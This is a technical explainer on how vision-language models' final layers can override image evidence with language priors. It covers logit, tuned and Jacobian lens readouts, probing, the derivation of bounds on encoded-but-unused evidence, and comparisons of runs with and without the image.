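# Language priors in the final layers of language models, and when to trust those layers for answers grounded in an image

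## How a vision-language model forms an answer, and what a language prior is

A vision-language model (also called a VLM, LVLM or MLLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. Given an image and a question, it writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most studies of these models' internals use open models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL, because anyone can read and change their internal vectors.

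The language part of the model has learned from enormous amounts of text how things usually look, for example that strawberries are red and chickens have two legs. A photograph can contradict these expectations. Sometimes the model then favours the answer that matches the image partway through its computation but still ends on the usual one, a pattern that some researchers call late-layer override. Others find that the model comes to favour the answer that matches the image only near the end. Anyone who wants to correct or cut the final layers therefore has to decide which layer to rely on when a middle layer and the last layer give different answers.

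### From the photograph to a word

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured everyday objects to contradict common knowledge. One example is a photograph of a blue strawberry with the question "What colour is this strawberry?"

An image encoder cuts the photograph into fixed-size patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small network, the projector, then maps these vectors to the width the language model uses, producing the visual tokens. The model puts these tokens in one sequence with the vectors for the words of the question and then processes both in the same way.

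The sequence now passes through a stack of decoder layers. Many models with about 7 billion parameters have 32 of them; the ten models that Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, compare have between 28 and 80. Each layer makes two updates at every position. Write $r^{(l-1)}$ for the vector that enters layer $l$. In a form equivalent to the one that Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, give, the updates are

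$$h^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attention}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{LN}(r^{(l-1)})\big)$$

$$r^{(l)} = h^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

where LN (layer normalisation) rescales a vector to a standard size.

The attention step consists of several attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the current position and the earlier ones, then copies in a mix of their content according to those weights. No other step moves information between positions, so the strawberry's blue color can affect the answer only if attention carries it to the position where the model produces that answer. Because attention cannot draw on later positions and LLaVA places the image before the question, information can move from the visual tokens to the question's words but not back.

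The MLP works on each position separately, detecting patterns in the vector and adding associated content to it. Zhu and colleagues review earlier research that likens the MLP to a memory, in which a pattern for "strawberry" produces something that favours "red". Attention tends to move information between positions, while the MLP tends to recall associations.

Both updates add to what was there before. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, a view that *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) credits to Elhage and colleagues (2021). If $a^{(l)}$ and $f^{(l)}$ stand for the outputs of the attention step and the MLP, the vector after the last layer $L$ is

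$$r^{(L)} = r^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big(a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}\big)$$

A late layer can therefore suppress "blue" only by adding something that cancels or outweighs it. Each layer computes its output from the running total, so the terms of the sum are not independent, and removing layer 24 also changes what layers 25 to 32 add.

At the last position the output head converts the final vector into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, $z = U^{\top} r^{(L)}$, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For two competing answers only the difference matters:

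$$\log \frac{p(\text{blue})}{p(\text{red})} = z_{\text{blue}} - z_{\text{red}}$$

Suppose the logit for "blue" is 3 higher than the logit for "red" after layer 24, and the last eight layers shift the difference by 4 in favour of "red". "Red" then finishes 1 ahead, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable as "blue". This arithmetic is approximate because real models normalise the vector again before the output head. The model emits a token, appends it to the sequence and runs again for the next one. The logit lens applies the same output head to an earlier layer to see which token leads there.

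In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) traced when image information enters this process in four LLaVA models. They blocked chosen attention links and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In the lower layers, general information about the whole image moved into the question's positions. In the middle layers, details of the relevant objects followed. The higher layers carried the combined result from the question to the last position. They used only questions that the models answered correctly, so the sequence describes normal successes and may not hold when the image conflicts with expectation. The answer also first appeared in lowercase and gained its capital letter later, so a new top token in a late layer is sometimes only a change from "blue" to "Blue".

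### Priors and grounded answers

A language prior is the answer, or tendency to answer, that the model would give from learned text patterns without consulting the image. The obvious way to find it is to ask the question with the image left out. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, do this for 24 models with multiple-choice questions about rare but real scenes. They record each model's answer without the image, $a_B$, and its answer with the image, $a_V$. Where $a_B$ differs from the correct visual answer $a^*$, there is a genuine conflict, and the prior adherence rate is the share of conflicts in which the model keeps its first answer:

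$$\mathrm{PAR} = \frac{\#\{a_V = a_B,\; a_B \neq a^*\}}{\#\{a_B \neq a^*\}}$$

The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5, 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 72% for the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model. Ma and colleagues conclude that scale does not solve the problem, though their results show that larger models usually do better. The overall rate falls with size in almost every model family, for instance from 63% to 37% between the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Large models still fail often, and in some categories of question they do no better than small ones.

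Priors also differ between models. Ma and colleagues found that agreement between models on the no-image answer falls below 80%, and that models can answer over 15% of the items in existing benchmarks correctly without an image. A test that relies on every model having a prior for red strawberries will therefore give misleading results for some models.

A model can have a language prior without following it. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Some women are playing __ on the beach", paired with a photograph in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. From the text alone, a model may predict "volleyball", which reflects its linguistic prior. If it still predicts "volleyball" when given the photograph, Fang and colleagues call this language bias. They measure the prior's strength by dividing the probability of the text-only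 answer by the combined probability of that answer and the correct word. If the model without the image gives "volleyball" 0.6 and "soccer" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Other papers use one term for both the prior and the bias. *VLind-Bench* (2024) describes the language prior problem as responding from textual patterns while disregarding the image, and *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) defines the prior as the model's reliance on such patterns. Both definitions describe what Fang and colleagues would call language bias.

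A grounded answer depends on the evidence supplied and agrees with it. A model that answers "red" when shown a photograph of a red strawberry is correct, but its answer isn't grounded if the model would have given the same answer to a blank page. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tests this dependence by removing the images. The open-weight models' scores on its benchmark then drop to between 1 and 9%, so most of their correct answers there did need the image.

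Following the prior is sometimes right. The correct answer to "What colour are most strawberries?" is "red", whatever the photograph shows. Golovanevsky and colleagues found that LLaVA-Next answered general colour questions correctly 84% of the time when shown an ordinary photograph, but only 38% of the time when shown a recoloured one. When asked about "this" object, the three models they tested reported the altered colour more than 80% of the time. A picture of a blue strawberry therefore doesn't always lead a model to answer "red", and a correction that always pushes towards the image would make answers to general questions worse.

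### Three conflicts that often share one name

Papers on language priors often put three situations together, and they need separating because the rival answer comes from a different place in each.

**The image contradicts text in the prompt.** If "This strawberry is green" appears before the question, the model can answer wrongly by copying that text, without any belief about strawberries. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes text that mentions an object missing from the image, text that gives an object the wrong attribute, and text that gets a relationship between objects wrong. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) paired a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and found that some models favour the image and others the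 caption.

Two tests of this kind recur in the literature on late layers. Conflict-VQA, from *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), contains 5,969 samples, each with an image, an open question, one passage that fits the image and one that contradicts it. PhD-icc, the incorrect-context part of the benchmark from *PhD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), consists of yes/no questions about everyday photographs, each preceded by text that contradicts the photograph.

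**The image contradicts learned knowledge.** The prompt contains nothing false, but the blue strawberry conflicts with what the model learned in training. The strawberry comes from Visual-Counterfact, a dataset that contains 575 recoloured objects and 877 images with reversed size relations, each with an unaltered counterpart. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLMBias, which mostly tests whether models can count parts of altered familiar things, such as the stripes of a four-striped Adidas logo or the legs of a three-legged chicken. Five leading models of early 2025 scored 100% on the unaltered versions and averaged 17% on the altered ones.

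VLMBias also shows a limit of the no-image test. "How many legs does this animal have?" has no particular answer without the image, because the model favours "two" only after it has recognised a chicken. Vo and colleagues therefore fix the expected wrong answer in advance and count how often models give it (76% of the time). The no-image test does work for the strawberry question, because that question names its object.

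This conflict can be hard to separate from the previous one. If the prompt claims that the blue strawberry is red, the prompt and the model's memory both favor "red", so a wrong answer doesn't show which one caused it. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) similarly criticizes studies that present context as images without controlling for the model's prior knowledge.

**The model names something plausible that is absent.** This can happen with an ordinary prompt and an ordinary image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach et al., 2018) gives the example of a caption that reads "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a photograph without a fork. A model trained only to continue text ranked "fork" first at that point in the caption, while a classifier that used only the image did not predict it. But a model can also name an absent object because it misclassifies what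 is in the image, which the paper lists beside language priors as a leading cause of hallucination. A hallucinated fork is therefore weak evidence of a prior until someone checks what a model predicts from the image alone.

Rohrbach and colleagues also introduced CHAIR, which compares captions with the objects actually in the image. It measures the share of mentioned objects that are absent and the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, which consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions concern absent objects, chosen at random, by overall frequency, or by how often they appear with the objects in the image.

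A method that makes the model pay less attention to a false passage may have no effect in the fork example. It is worth checking which of these tests a paper used before accepting its claim that a method "reduces language priors".

### When the layers disagree, and how late is "late"

In the strawberry example, layer 20 of 32 might favour "blue" while layer 32 favours "red". The last layer may be more reliable because training scores the final output, so the output head fits that layer's vectors best. The twelve layers in between may also have done useful work, such as registering that the question contained the word "most" rather than "this". But the middle layer may be more reliable if the evidence from the image had arrived by then and the later additions came from text patterns. Conflict-VQA reports that late layers sometimes help and sometimes hurt.

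The depths reported in published studies vary too much to give a general rule. In *MLLM Can See?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) find that correct object words stand out mainly in layers 20 to 28 of a 32-layer LLaVA model. In their worked example, these words lose probability sharply from about layer 30. The Conflict-VQA study puts the typical shift in the prediction at 75% of depth, or layer 24 of 32. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues find that the image's colour first overtakes the expected one at depths ranging from about layer 11 of 30 to layer 20 of 28. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) report that the decision forms over 7 to 16 layers, starting between 52 and 76% of depth.

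These figures also describe different events: a drop in probability, an abrupt change of prediction, a crossing of two logits, and a range of layers where swapping internal vectors changes the outcome. Layer numbers can't be compared directly between models of different depths. Layer 20 is 71% of the way through the 28 layers of Qwen2-VL-7B but 25% of the way through the 80 layers of Qwen2-VL-72B. If "late" means the last quarter, it begins at layer 22 in the smaller model and 61 in the larger one.

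## Reading the preferred answer at each layer

A model converts a vector into word scores only after its last layer. To find out which answer scores highest at layer 20, a researcher has to do that conversion early. The usual tool is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It converts the vector from an intermediate layer into word scores as if that vector came from the last layer.

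### The logit lens, worked through

Before the output head, the model normalises the vector one last time. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives a common form of this step: divide the vector by its typical size, then multiply each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$. In the notation of the previous section, the logit lens at layer $l$ is

$$z^{(l)} = U^{\top} N\big(r^{(l)}\big), \qquad N(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r}{\mathrm{rms}(r)}$$

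where rms is the root mean square of the vector's entries and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. At the last layer this is exactly the model's output, so any doubt about the method concerns the earlier layers.

Suppose a 32-layer model receives the photograph of the blue strawberry. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that 32,000 other tokens have a logit of 0 at every layer. With invented logits for the two colours, the readout might look like this:

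| Layer (of 32) | Logit of "blue" | Logit of "red" | p(blue) | p(red) | log p(blue)/p(red) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.02% | 0.04% | −0.5 |
| 24 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 20% | 1% | +3.0 |
| 32 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 27% | 73% | −1.0 |

The log ratio of "blue" to the competing colour falls from 3 at layer 24 to −1 at layer 32. The probability of "blue" still rises from 20% to 27%, because both colours gain probability relative to the rest of the vocabulary. The override is therefore visible in the log ratio but not in a plot of p(blue) alone.

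The log ratio can also mislead. At layer 16 "red" is ahead, but the two colours together hold only 0.06% of the probability, so this is hardly a preference. The same happens in real models, even at the last layer. In the colour test by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next scored the image's colour only 0.6 to 1.0 logits above the expected one, and the image's colour ranked between 69th and 559th in the vocabulary. A colour can have the higher score even when the model's next word would probably be something else, so ranks are worth reporting alongside the log ratio.

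The normalisation also affects what a change in the margin means. Write $u_{\text{blue}}$ for the column of $U$ that belongs to "blue". Then

$$z^{(l)}_{\text{blue}} - z^{(l)}_{\text{red}} = \frac{(u_{\text{blue}} - u_{\text{red}})^{\top}\big(\gamma \odot r^{(l)}\big)}{\mathrm{rms}\big(r^{(l)}\big)}$$

If a late layer adds a long vector unrelated to either colour, the denominator grows and the margin shrinks, even though the layer has added nothing against "blue". This can't change the margin's sign, so a reversal is better evidence of an override than a shrinking lead or a falling probability.

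Some papers leave out the normalisation, which makes the probabilities depend on the length of the vector. One example is the formula in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024). The omission matters most at the image positions, because Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found in *LATENTLENS* that the vectors of visual tokens are often 10 to 100 times longer than those of text tokens.

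### Why a middle layer can give a false reading

The original post gives two reasons why the logit lens works. Each layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the meaning of a direction stable from layer to layer. The usual penalty on large weights also favors spreading the computation over many small changes. Neither guarantees that the logit lens will work. A model could rotate the vector at every layer without losing any information, and the logit lens would then return nonsense, because training fits the output head only to vectors from the last layer.

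Information can also be at a position the researcher isn't reading. In one of the post's examples, the text given to GPT-2 contains "when people say plasma" and later begins the same phrase again. GPT-2 correctly continues with "plasma", but at the last position the word becomes the top prediction only in the final layers. At the first occurrence of "plasma", the word stays highly ranked through the middle layers. An answer that appears only in late layers at one position may therefore have been available in earlier layers at another.

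Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured how far the logit lens can be off in text-only models. They first wrote the model's true output in terms of an intermediate vector:

$$z = U^{\top} N\Big(r^{(l)} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} \big(a^{(k)} + f^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the later layers' additions to zero. If those layers add roughly the same thing to every input, every intermediate readout lacks that constant part, and some words will look too likely whatever the input is. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the readout's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the averaged final output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models from the same family, differed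 by only 0.0068 bits despite their very different sizes. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the last word the model had read.

The bias in GPT-Neo persisted until the end of the network, which is a problem for anyone studying late layers. If the logit lens overrates "blue" at layer 24 for every photograph, and the bias disappears by layer 32, the readout will show a switch from "blue" to "red" that is unrelated to the strawberry's color.

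### Readouts that correct for depth

The tuned lens inserts a learned translation before the output head:

$$z^{(l)}_{\text{tuned}} = U^{\top} N\big(A_l\, r^{(l)} + b_l\big)$$

The vector $b_l$ represents what the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_l$ converts layer $l$'s encoding into the last layer's. Belrose and colleagues froze the model and trained one such pair per layer to match the readout as closely as possible to the model's final probabilities. This sharply reduced the readout's bias and improved its predictions at every depth. The correction can also change where a step in the computation appears by several layers. When *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model reaches "worst" after "best of times", the tuned lens showed the relevant steps about six layers earlier than the logit lens did.

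The tuned lens can hide an override because it is trained to predict the model's final answer, even when that answer is wrong. If its training data contain many recoloured objects, the translation for layer 24 can learn that the vectors for such objects usually lead to "red", and it will then show "red" at that layer. The switch to "red" disappears from the plot even though layers 25 to 32 still carried it out. Training the translations on ordinary material reduces this risk, but a switch that appears only under the logit lens remains ambiguous, because the logit lens may be biased or the tuned lens may have predicted the final answer early.

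The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in 2026, avoids training on the final answer. It measures how a small change to the vector at layer $l$ alters the last layer's vectors, at the same position $t$ and at later positions $t'$, and averages this over a thousand prompts:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial r^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial r^{(l)}_{t}}\right], \qquad z^{(l)}_{\text{Jac}} = U^{\top} N\big(J_l\, r^{(l)}\big)$$

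According to *U-Space* (2026), even ten prompts are enough to produce a Jacobian lens that beats the established alternatives. This lens ranks the words that a vector tends to make the model produce now or later in the text, whereas the logit lens concerns only the next token. In the worked example from the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, the top words were concepts related to the task until the final few layers, where the predicted next token replaced them. The Jacobian lens can therefore show an abrupt late change even when the image and the language prior do not conflict.

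In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the choice of readout reverses the conclusion. They connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters and 78 layers, and trained only the projector between them. For photographs of dogs on grass, they compared the scores of "dog" and "grass" at each image patch. Under the logit lens, "grass" scored higher almost everywhere in the early layers, and "dog" began to score higher on the dog's patches only in the middle layers. This made it look as if the language model had to work out the object first. Under the Jacobian lens, "dog" scored higher on those patches from layer 12.

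A control by Lee and colleagues explains the difference. They checked whether "dog" beat "cat" on the cat's own patches in photographs of cats. Under the logit lens, "dog" beat "cat" until about layer 45, so the early readings reflected a preference between words and not what was in the picture. The Jacobian lens is not always better, though. On three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, it gave weak results on the same test, and the logit lens distinguished dogs from cats better in the late layers.

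### Reading the visual tokens

Several papers apply the logit lens at image-patch positions to see what the model has registered there. The results often look poor. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), patches in late layers decoded to commas and articles. After the researchers removed a component that the visual vectors shared with text in general, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

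Krojer and colleagues show how much the logit lens misses at these positions. Their method, LatentLens, describes visual tokens without using the output head. They ran about three million short image descriptions through the language model and stored the vectors of the words in context at eight layers. For a visual token at any layer, they found the five stored vectors closest to it in direction and took the matching words as its description. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the image. Across 15 models and all the layers tested, 68% of visual tokens passed, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a comparison with the model's input vocabulary.

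The test is generous, since a word also counts if it names a related concept or something elsewhere in the picture, but it was equally generous to all three methods, and the judge agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. The gap probably has to do with where visual tokens sit in the language model's space. Even at the input, they most resembled text vectors from middle layers, such as 8 to 16, and an output head fitted to the last layer decodes such vectors poorly. The tuned lens did not solve this. Krojer and colleagues compared four models, and on the one where the logit lens worked best, using the tuned lens instead lowered the share of interpretable tokens from 34% to 25%.

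A blank logit-lens result at an image patch is therefore poor evidence that the model missed something. LatentLens describes a patch but does not score "blue" against "red" as answers to a question, so it can't replace the logit lens for tracking an override. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the descriptions relate to what the model outputs.

### Decodable information and used information

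To train a probe, a researcher collects one layer's vectors for many photographs, labels each vector with the colour in the photograph and fits a classifier to predict that label. A probe is more sensitive than the logit lens because it uses whatever direction separates the labels best, rather than the fixed direction $u_{\text{blue}} - u_{\text{red}}$. In GLM-5.2, a probe distinguished object patches from background with an AUC of 0.96 using only the projector's output, before any decoder layer. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) All 78 decoder layers together raised the AUC by at most 0.03.

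A probe's sensitivity is also a problem, because the probe can succeed by using a pattern that the model's later layers never use. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained probes for the image's colour a tenth of the way through seven models and reached an AUC above 0.86 in each. The probes' confidence differed by less than 0.03 between photographs where the model's final answer was the image's colour and those where it was the expected colour. The image's colour could be decoded in both cases, so its presence can't explain which answer the model gave. When the model answered with the expected colour, either the later layers failed to use the information about the image's colour or something else outweighed it.

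The logit lens has the same limitation. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank first. To learn whether the model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change it, for instance by activation patching, and see whether the answer changes.

In a test of this kind, Lee and colleagues added the Jacobian lens's direction for "cat" to the dog's patches in GLM-5.2, and "cat" overtook "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 combinations of image and layer. Adding the logit lens's direction for "cat" at the same strength changed the answer in at most one. On the Qwen3 models, the Jacobian directions changed the answer in at most one case in 12 at any strength, though the models all described the images correctly. They note that in these smaller models, a direction can be good for reading a concept and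 still have no effect on the output.

### Position, spelling and averages

**Position.** Most studies of overrides read the last position of the prompt, because the model produces its answer there. In the early layers, this position may contain little about the image because attention has not yet moved the information there. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) notes that readouts at the image positions depend only on the image, because the question comes later. They therefore can't show whether the model will answer differently for "this strawberry" and "most strawberries".

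If a model begins its answer with "The strawberry is", no colour should rank first at the end of the prompt, so comparing "blue" with "red" there compares words the model isn't about to output. To avoid this, the researcher can ask for a one-word answer, or supply the opening words and read the position just before the colour.

Jiang and colleagues instead take the highest probability that an object's name reaches at any image position and any layer. This score is useful for judging whether the object is present, but it discards the layer where the evidence appeared.

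"blue", "Blue" and "blue" with a leading space are different tokens, so the researcher has to decide which count as the answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues tracked two spellings per answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues took the highest logit among six spellings, which moved the colour shown in the image from an average rank of 170 to 2.8 in BLIP-2.

Taking the highest logit among an answer's spellings is still a choice, because the answer's actual probability is the sum over all of them. With six spellings per answer, switching from the maximum to the sum can shift the log ratio by up to $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$, which is more than the whole margin of InternVL2 or LLaVA-Next. Words that span several tokens are even harder to score. Jiang and colleagues use the word's most probable token, so a photograph of a dog could raise the score of "hot dog".

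Averaged curves can cross at a layer where no single example switches answers. If half the examples switch at layer 14 of 32 and half at layer 26, the averages may cross near layer 20. An average can also hide failures. At the last layer, InternVL2 favours the answer that matches the image on average, yet the expected colour still leads in about 42% of the colour examples. In a single example, the lead can change back and forth between layers, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues count a crossing only if the lead persists at the following layer.

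### A procedure for two readouts

1. Before looking at any results, fix the position, the spellings and the number of consecutive layers for which a lead must hold. Use the same number of spellings for both answers.
2. Apply the logit lens, with the final normalisation, to every example at every layer. Record the log ratio and both ranks, and check that the last layer reproduces the model's actual output.
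3. Repeat the measurement with a tuned lens or a Jacobian lens. Fit it on ordinary images and text, and keep the conflict examples out.
4. Run both readouts on the unaltered photographs too. If "blue" also leads at layer 24 when the strawberry is red, the lead comes from the readout and says nothing about the image.
5. Count changes in both directions, from "blue" to "red" and from "red" to "blue". Anyone who searches 32 layers for one that has the right answer will sometimes find it by chance.
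6. Report the results of both readouts, per example as well as on average. Call a change of answer real only if it appears in both, and list a change that appears in only one as unresolved.

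## Checking whether the model encoded the image evidence at all

Late layers can only overturn "blue" if earlier layers held something that supported it. If the image encoder never registered the strawberry's colour, changing layers 25 to 32 won't recover it. *Encoded but Unused* calls this a visual-representation failure, as opposed to a visual-utilization failure, where the model encoded the evidence but didn't use it successfully. A model that describes a red traffic light as green could have failed in either way, and you can't tell which from its answer alone.

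Late-layer override is one kind of utilization failure. Attention may also fail to carry the colour to the position where the model answers, or it may carry the colour of a different object. The share of errors that are utilization failures is therefore an upper bound on the share that the late layers could have caused.

### A probe that ranks the right answer against its rivals

*Encoded but Unused* tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about the colour, material or shape of one object in a photograph. Each question listed the allowed answers (11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes) in random order. The 6,074 images come from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset of everyday scenes with labels for where each object is and what it looks like.

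To answer correctly, a model has to find the object and register its attribute. The VELens probe tests for each separately and reports evidence only if both tests succeed.

The attribute test uses the visual tokens inside the object's marked region. It applies the logit lens to each of these tokens at every layer and ranks the whole vocabulary. Let $T^+$ be four spellings of the correct colour and $T^-$ the same spellings of the other colours. The score of visual token $k$ at layer $l$ is the share of rival tokens that rank below the best-placed correct spelling:

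$$s_l(k) = \frac{1}{|T^-|} \sum_{u \in T^-} \mathbb{1}\Big[\mathrm{rank}_l(k,u) > \min_{v \in T^+} \mathrm{rank}_l(k,v)\Big]$$

Suppose the highest-ranked spelling of "red" is 900th, and 30 of the 40 tokens for other colours rank lower. The score is then 0.75. Tokens that don't name a colour, such as commas and articles, don't affect it. The probe averages the scores over the region to get one number per layer. A logistic regression with a learned weight for each layer then predicts whether the object is red.

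For colours in LLaVA, this test reached an AUC of 0.97. The maximum-probability score of Jiang and colleagues reached 0.79.

The best object test uses attention instead of ranks. It measures how strongly the object's name in the question attends to the marked region compared with the rest of the image. A positive result shows that the model has encoded the object and has also begun to attend to the right region. With this test, the full probe reached an AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen.

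### What the bounds say and what they assume

The probe found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. The probe can miss evidence or give the correct answer without any, so the researchers also derived bounds on the true share.

Write $\mu$ for the share of errors in which the model encoded enough evidence. Let $M(X) = 1$ if the probe finds evidence in photograph $X$ and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers made two altered versions of each photograph: $X_-$ adds noise to the object, and $X_+$ blurs everything around it. The correct answer stays the same in both. With all probabilities taken over the model's original errors,

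$$1 - \frac{P(M(X)=0)}{P(M(X_-)=0)} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{P(M(X)=1)}{P(M(X_+)=1)}$$

The lower bound compares how often the probe finds nothing in the original photographs with how often it finds nothing in the noisy ones. If it usually finds nothing when noise hides the object but rarely finds nothing in the originals, few of the originals can lack the evidence.

The proof splits the errors by whether the evidence is really there, with $\phi = 1$ if it is and $\phi = 0$ if it isn't:

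$$P(M(X)=0) = P(M(X)=0 \mid \phi=1)\,\mu + P(M(X)=0 \mid \phi=0)\,(1-\mu)$$

The first term can't be negative, so dropping it leaves a quantity no larger than the left side. The researchers assume that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as in the noisy photographs. Replacing $P(M(X)=0 \mid \phi=0)$ with $P(M(X_-)=0)$ and rearranging gives the lower bound. The upper bound follows in the same way, assuming that the probe detects evidence that is truly present at least as often as when the surroundings are blurred.

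The lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. LLaVA's figure implies that the probe found no evidence in about 69% of the noisy versions, since $1 - 0.156/0.693 \approx 0.775$. The upper bound is not very informative. The probe found evidence in 88.8% of the versions with blurred surroundings, which puts LLaVA's upper bound at about 95%.

The researchers chose a moderate noise level of 30%, at which the object is still recognisable. This choice was cautious because stronger noise would have produced a higher lower bound. The probe's detection rate among LLaVA's original errors also fell with noise, as it should, from 86.5% at 0% noise to 10.4% at 90%. Over the same range, the model's overall error rate rose from 39.2% to 74.7%.

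The assumption behind the lower bound is harder to defend, and nobody can check it directly because $\phi$ is unobservable. Suppose a model recognises a strawberry but fails to encode its colour. The strawberry's patches may still favour "red" by association, and the probe would report that as evidence. Heavy enough noise hides the strawberry's identity as well as its colour, which makes this association less likely. The rate at which the probe finds no evidence could therefore be lower when the model fails to encode the colour than when the photograph is noisy, which is the opposite of what the proof needs. If the rate for unencoded colours were 40% instead of 69%, LLaVA's lower bound would drop from 77.5% to 61%. Recoloured objects would provide a stricter test, because association would then favour the wrong colour.

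An intervention gives some independent support for the split. Multiplying the attention weight on the object's region by about 7.4 at every layer, before renormalising, corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. It also turned 4.7% of previously correct answers into errors. About three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, and because the intervention changed every layer, it can't show where the model lost the evidence.

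The probe also found no single layer where evidence generally appears. In Qwen, evidence of material was already strong in early layers, while evidence of colour and of the object rose sharply near the end. This late rise doesn't mean that Qwen first encodes colour there, because the output head decodes late vectors best. Colour that reached the image positions only in the last layer would also come too late for any attention step to carry it to the answer.

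The estimates cover simple questions about one object. The researchers note that counting and spatial relations would need a different probe, so the figures don't apply to the altered logos and animals in VLMBias.

Questions that require outside knowledge add another possible cause of error. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tested four models on questions such as where a pictured moth is native. They first checked whether each model recognised the subject by requiring it to accept the correct name and reject three wrong ones. If a model recognised the subject but answered wrongly, they asked again with the name in the question.

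Recognition failed for 6 to 26% of the questions about plants and animals, depending on the model. In another 13 to 21%, the model answered correctly only when the question named the subject. In 51 to 64%, it recognised the subject but still answered incorrectly when given the name, which suggests that it lacked the fact. These categories describe the model's behaviour under the tests and don't establish causes. Still, a correction that favours visual evidence is unlikely to help a model that recognises the moth but doesn't know where it lives.

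### Comparing runs with and without the image

A simpler check needs no probe: run the same question with and without the image and compare the outputs. Jensen–Shannon divergence expresses the difference as one number. Let $p$ be the probabilities of the next token with the image, $q$ the probabilities without it, and $m = (p+q)/2$ their average. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

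The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no possible token in common.

Suppose "blue" and "red" are the only candidates, and "blue" has a probability of 5% without the image. If the image raises it to 80%, the answer changes to "blue" and the divergence is 0.48. If the image raises it only to 30%, the model still answers "red", but the divergence is 0.09, so the measure detects an influence that comparing the answers with and without the image would miss.

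A large divergence doesn't show whether the image influenced the answer in the right direction. An image of a blue strawberry that makes the model answer "green" also produces a large divergence. A small divergence could mean that the model didn't encode the colour, that later layers outweighed it, or that the photograph shows an ordinary red strawberry.

How the image is removed also matters, because leaving it out shortens the input and changes its format, whereas a blank picture keeps the format the same. Vo and colleagues used a white canvas and discarded every question that any of their four models could then answer. Wang and colleagues ran the model without the image to see whether a hallucinated word remained likely. Blurring the photograph instead of removing it makes the comparison more gradual.

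*Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* applies the comparison inside the network. At each layer, the researchers took the vector at the last position from both runs and computed the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction. They then divided the questions into those where removing the image changed the model's answer and those where it didn't. With $D_l^{\text{change}}$ and $D_l^{\text{same}}$ for the average distances in these groups, the Visual Integration Point is the layer $l^*$ from which the gap stays above a threshold $\tau$:

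$$D_l^{\text{change}} - D_l^{\text{same}} > \tau \quad \text{for all } l \ge l^*$$

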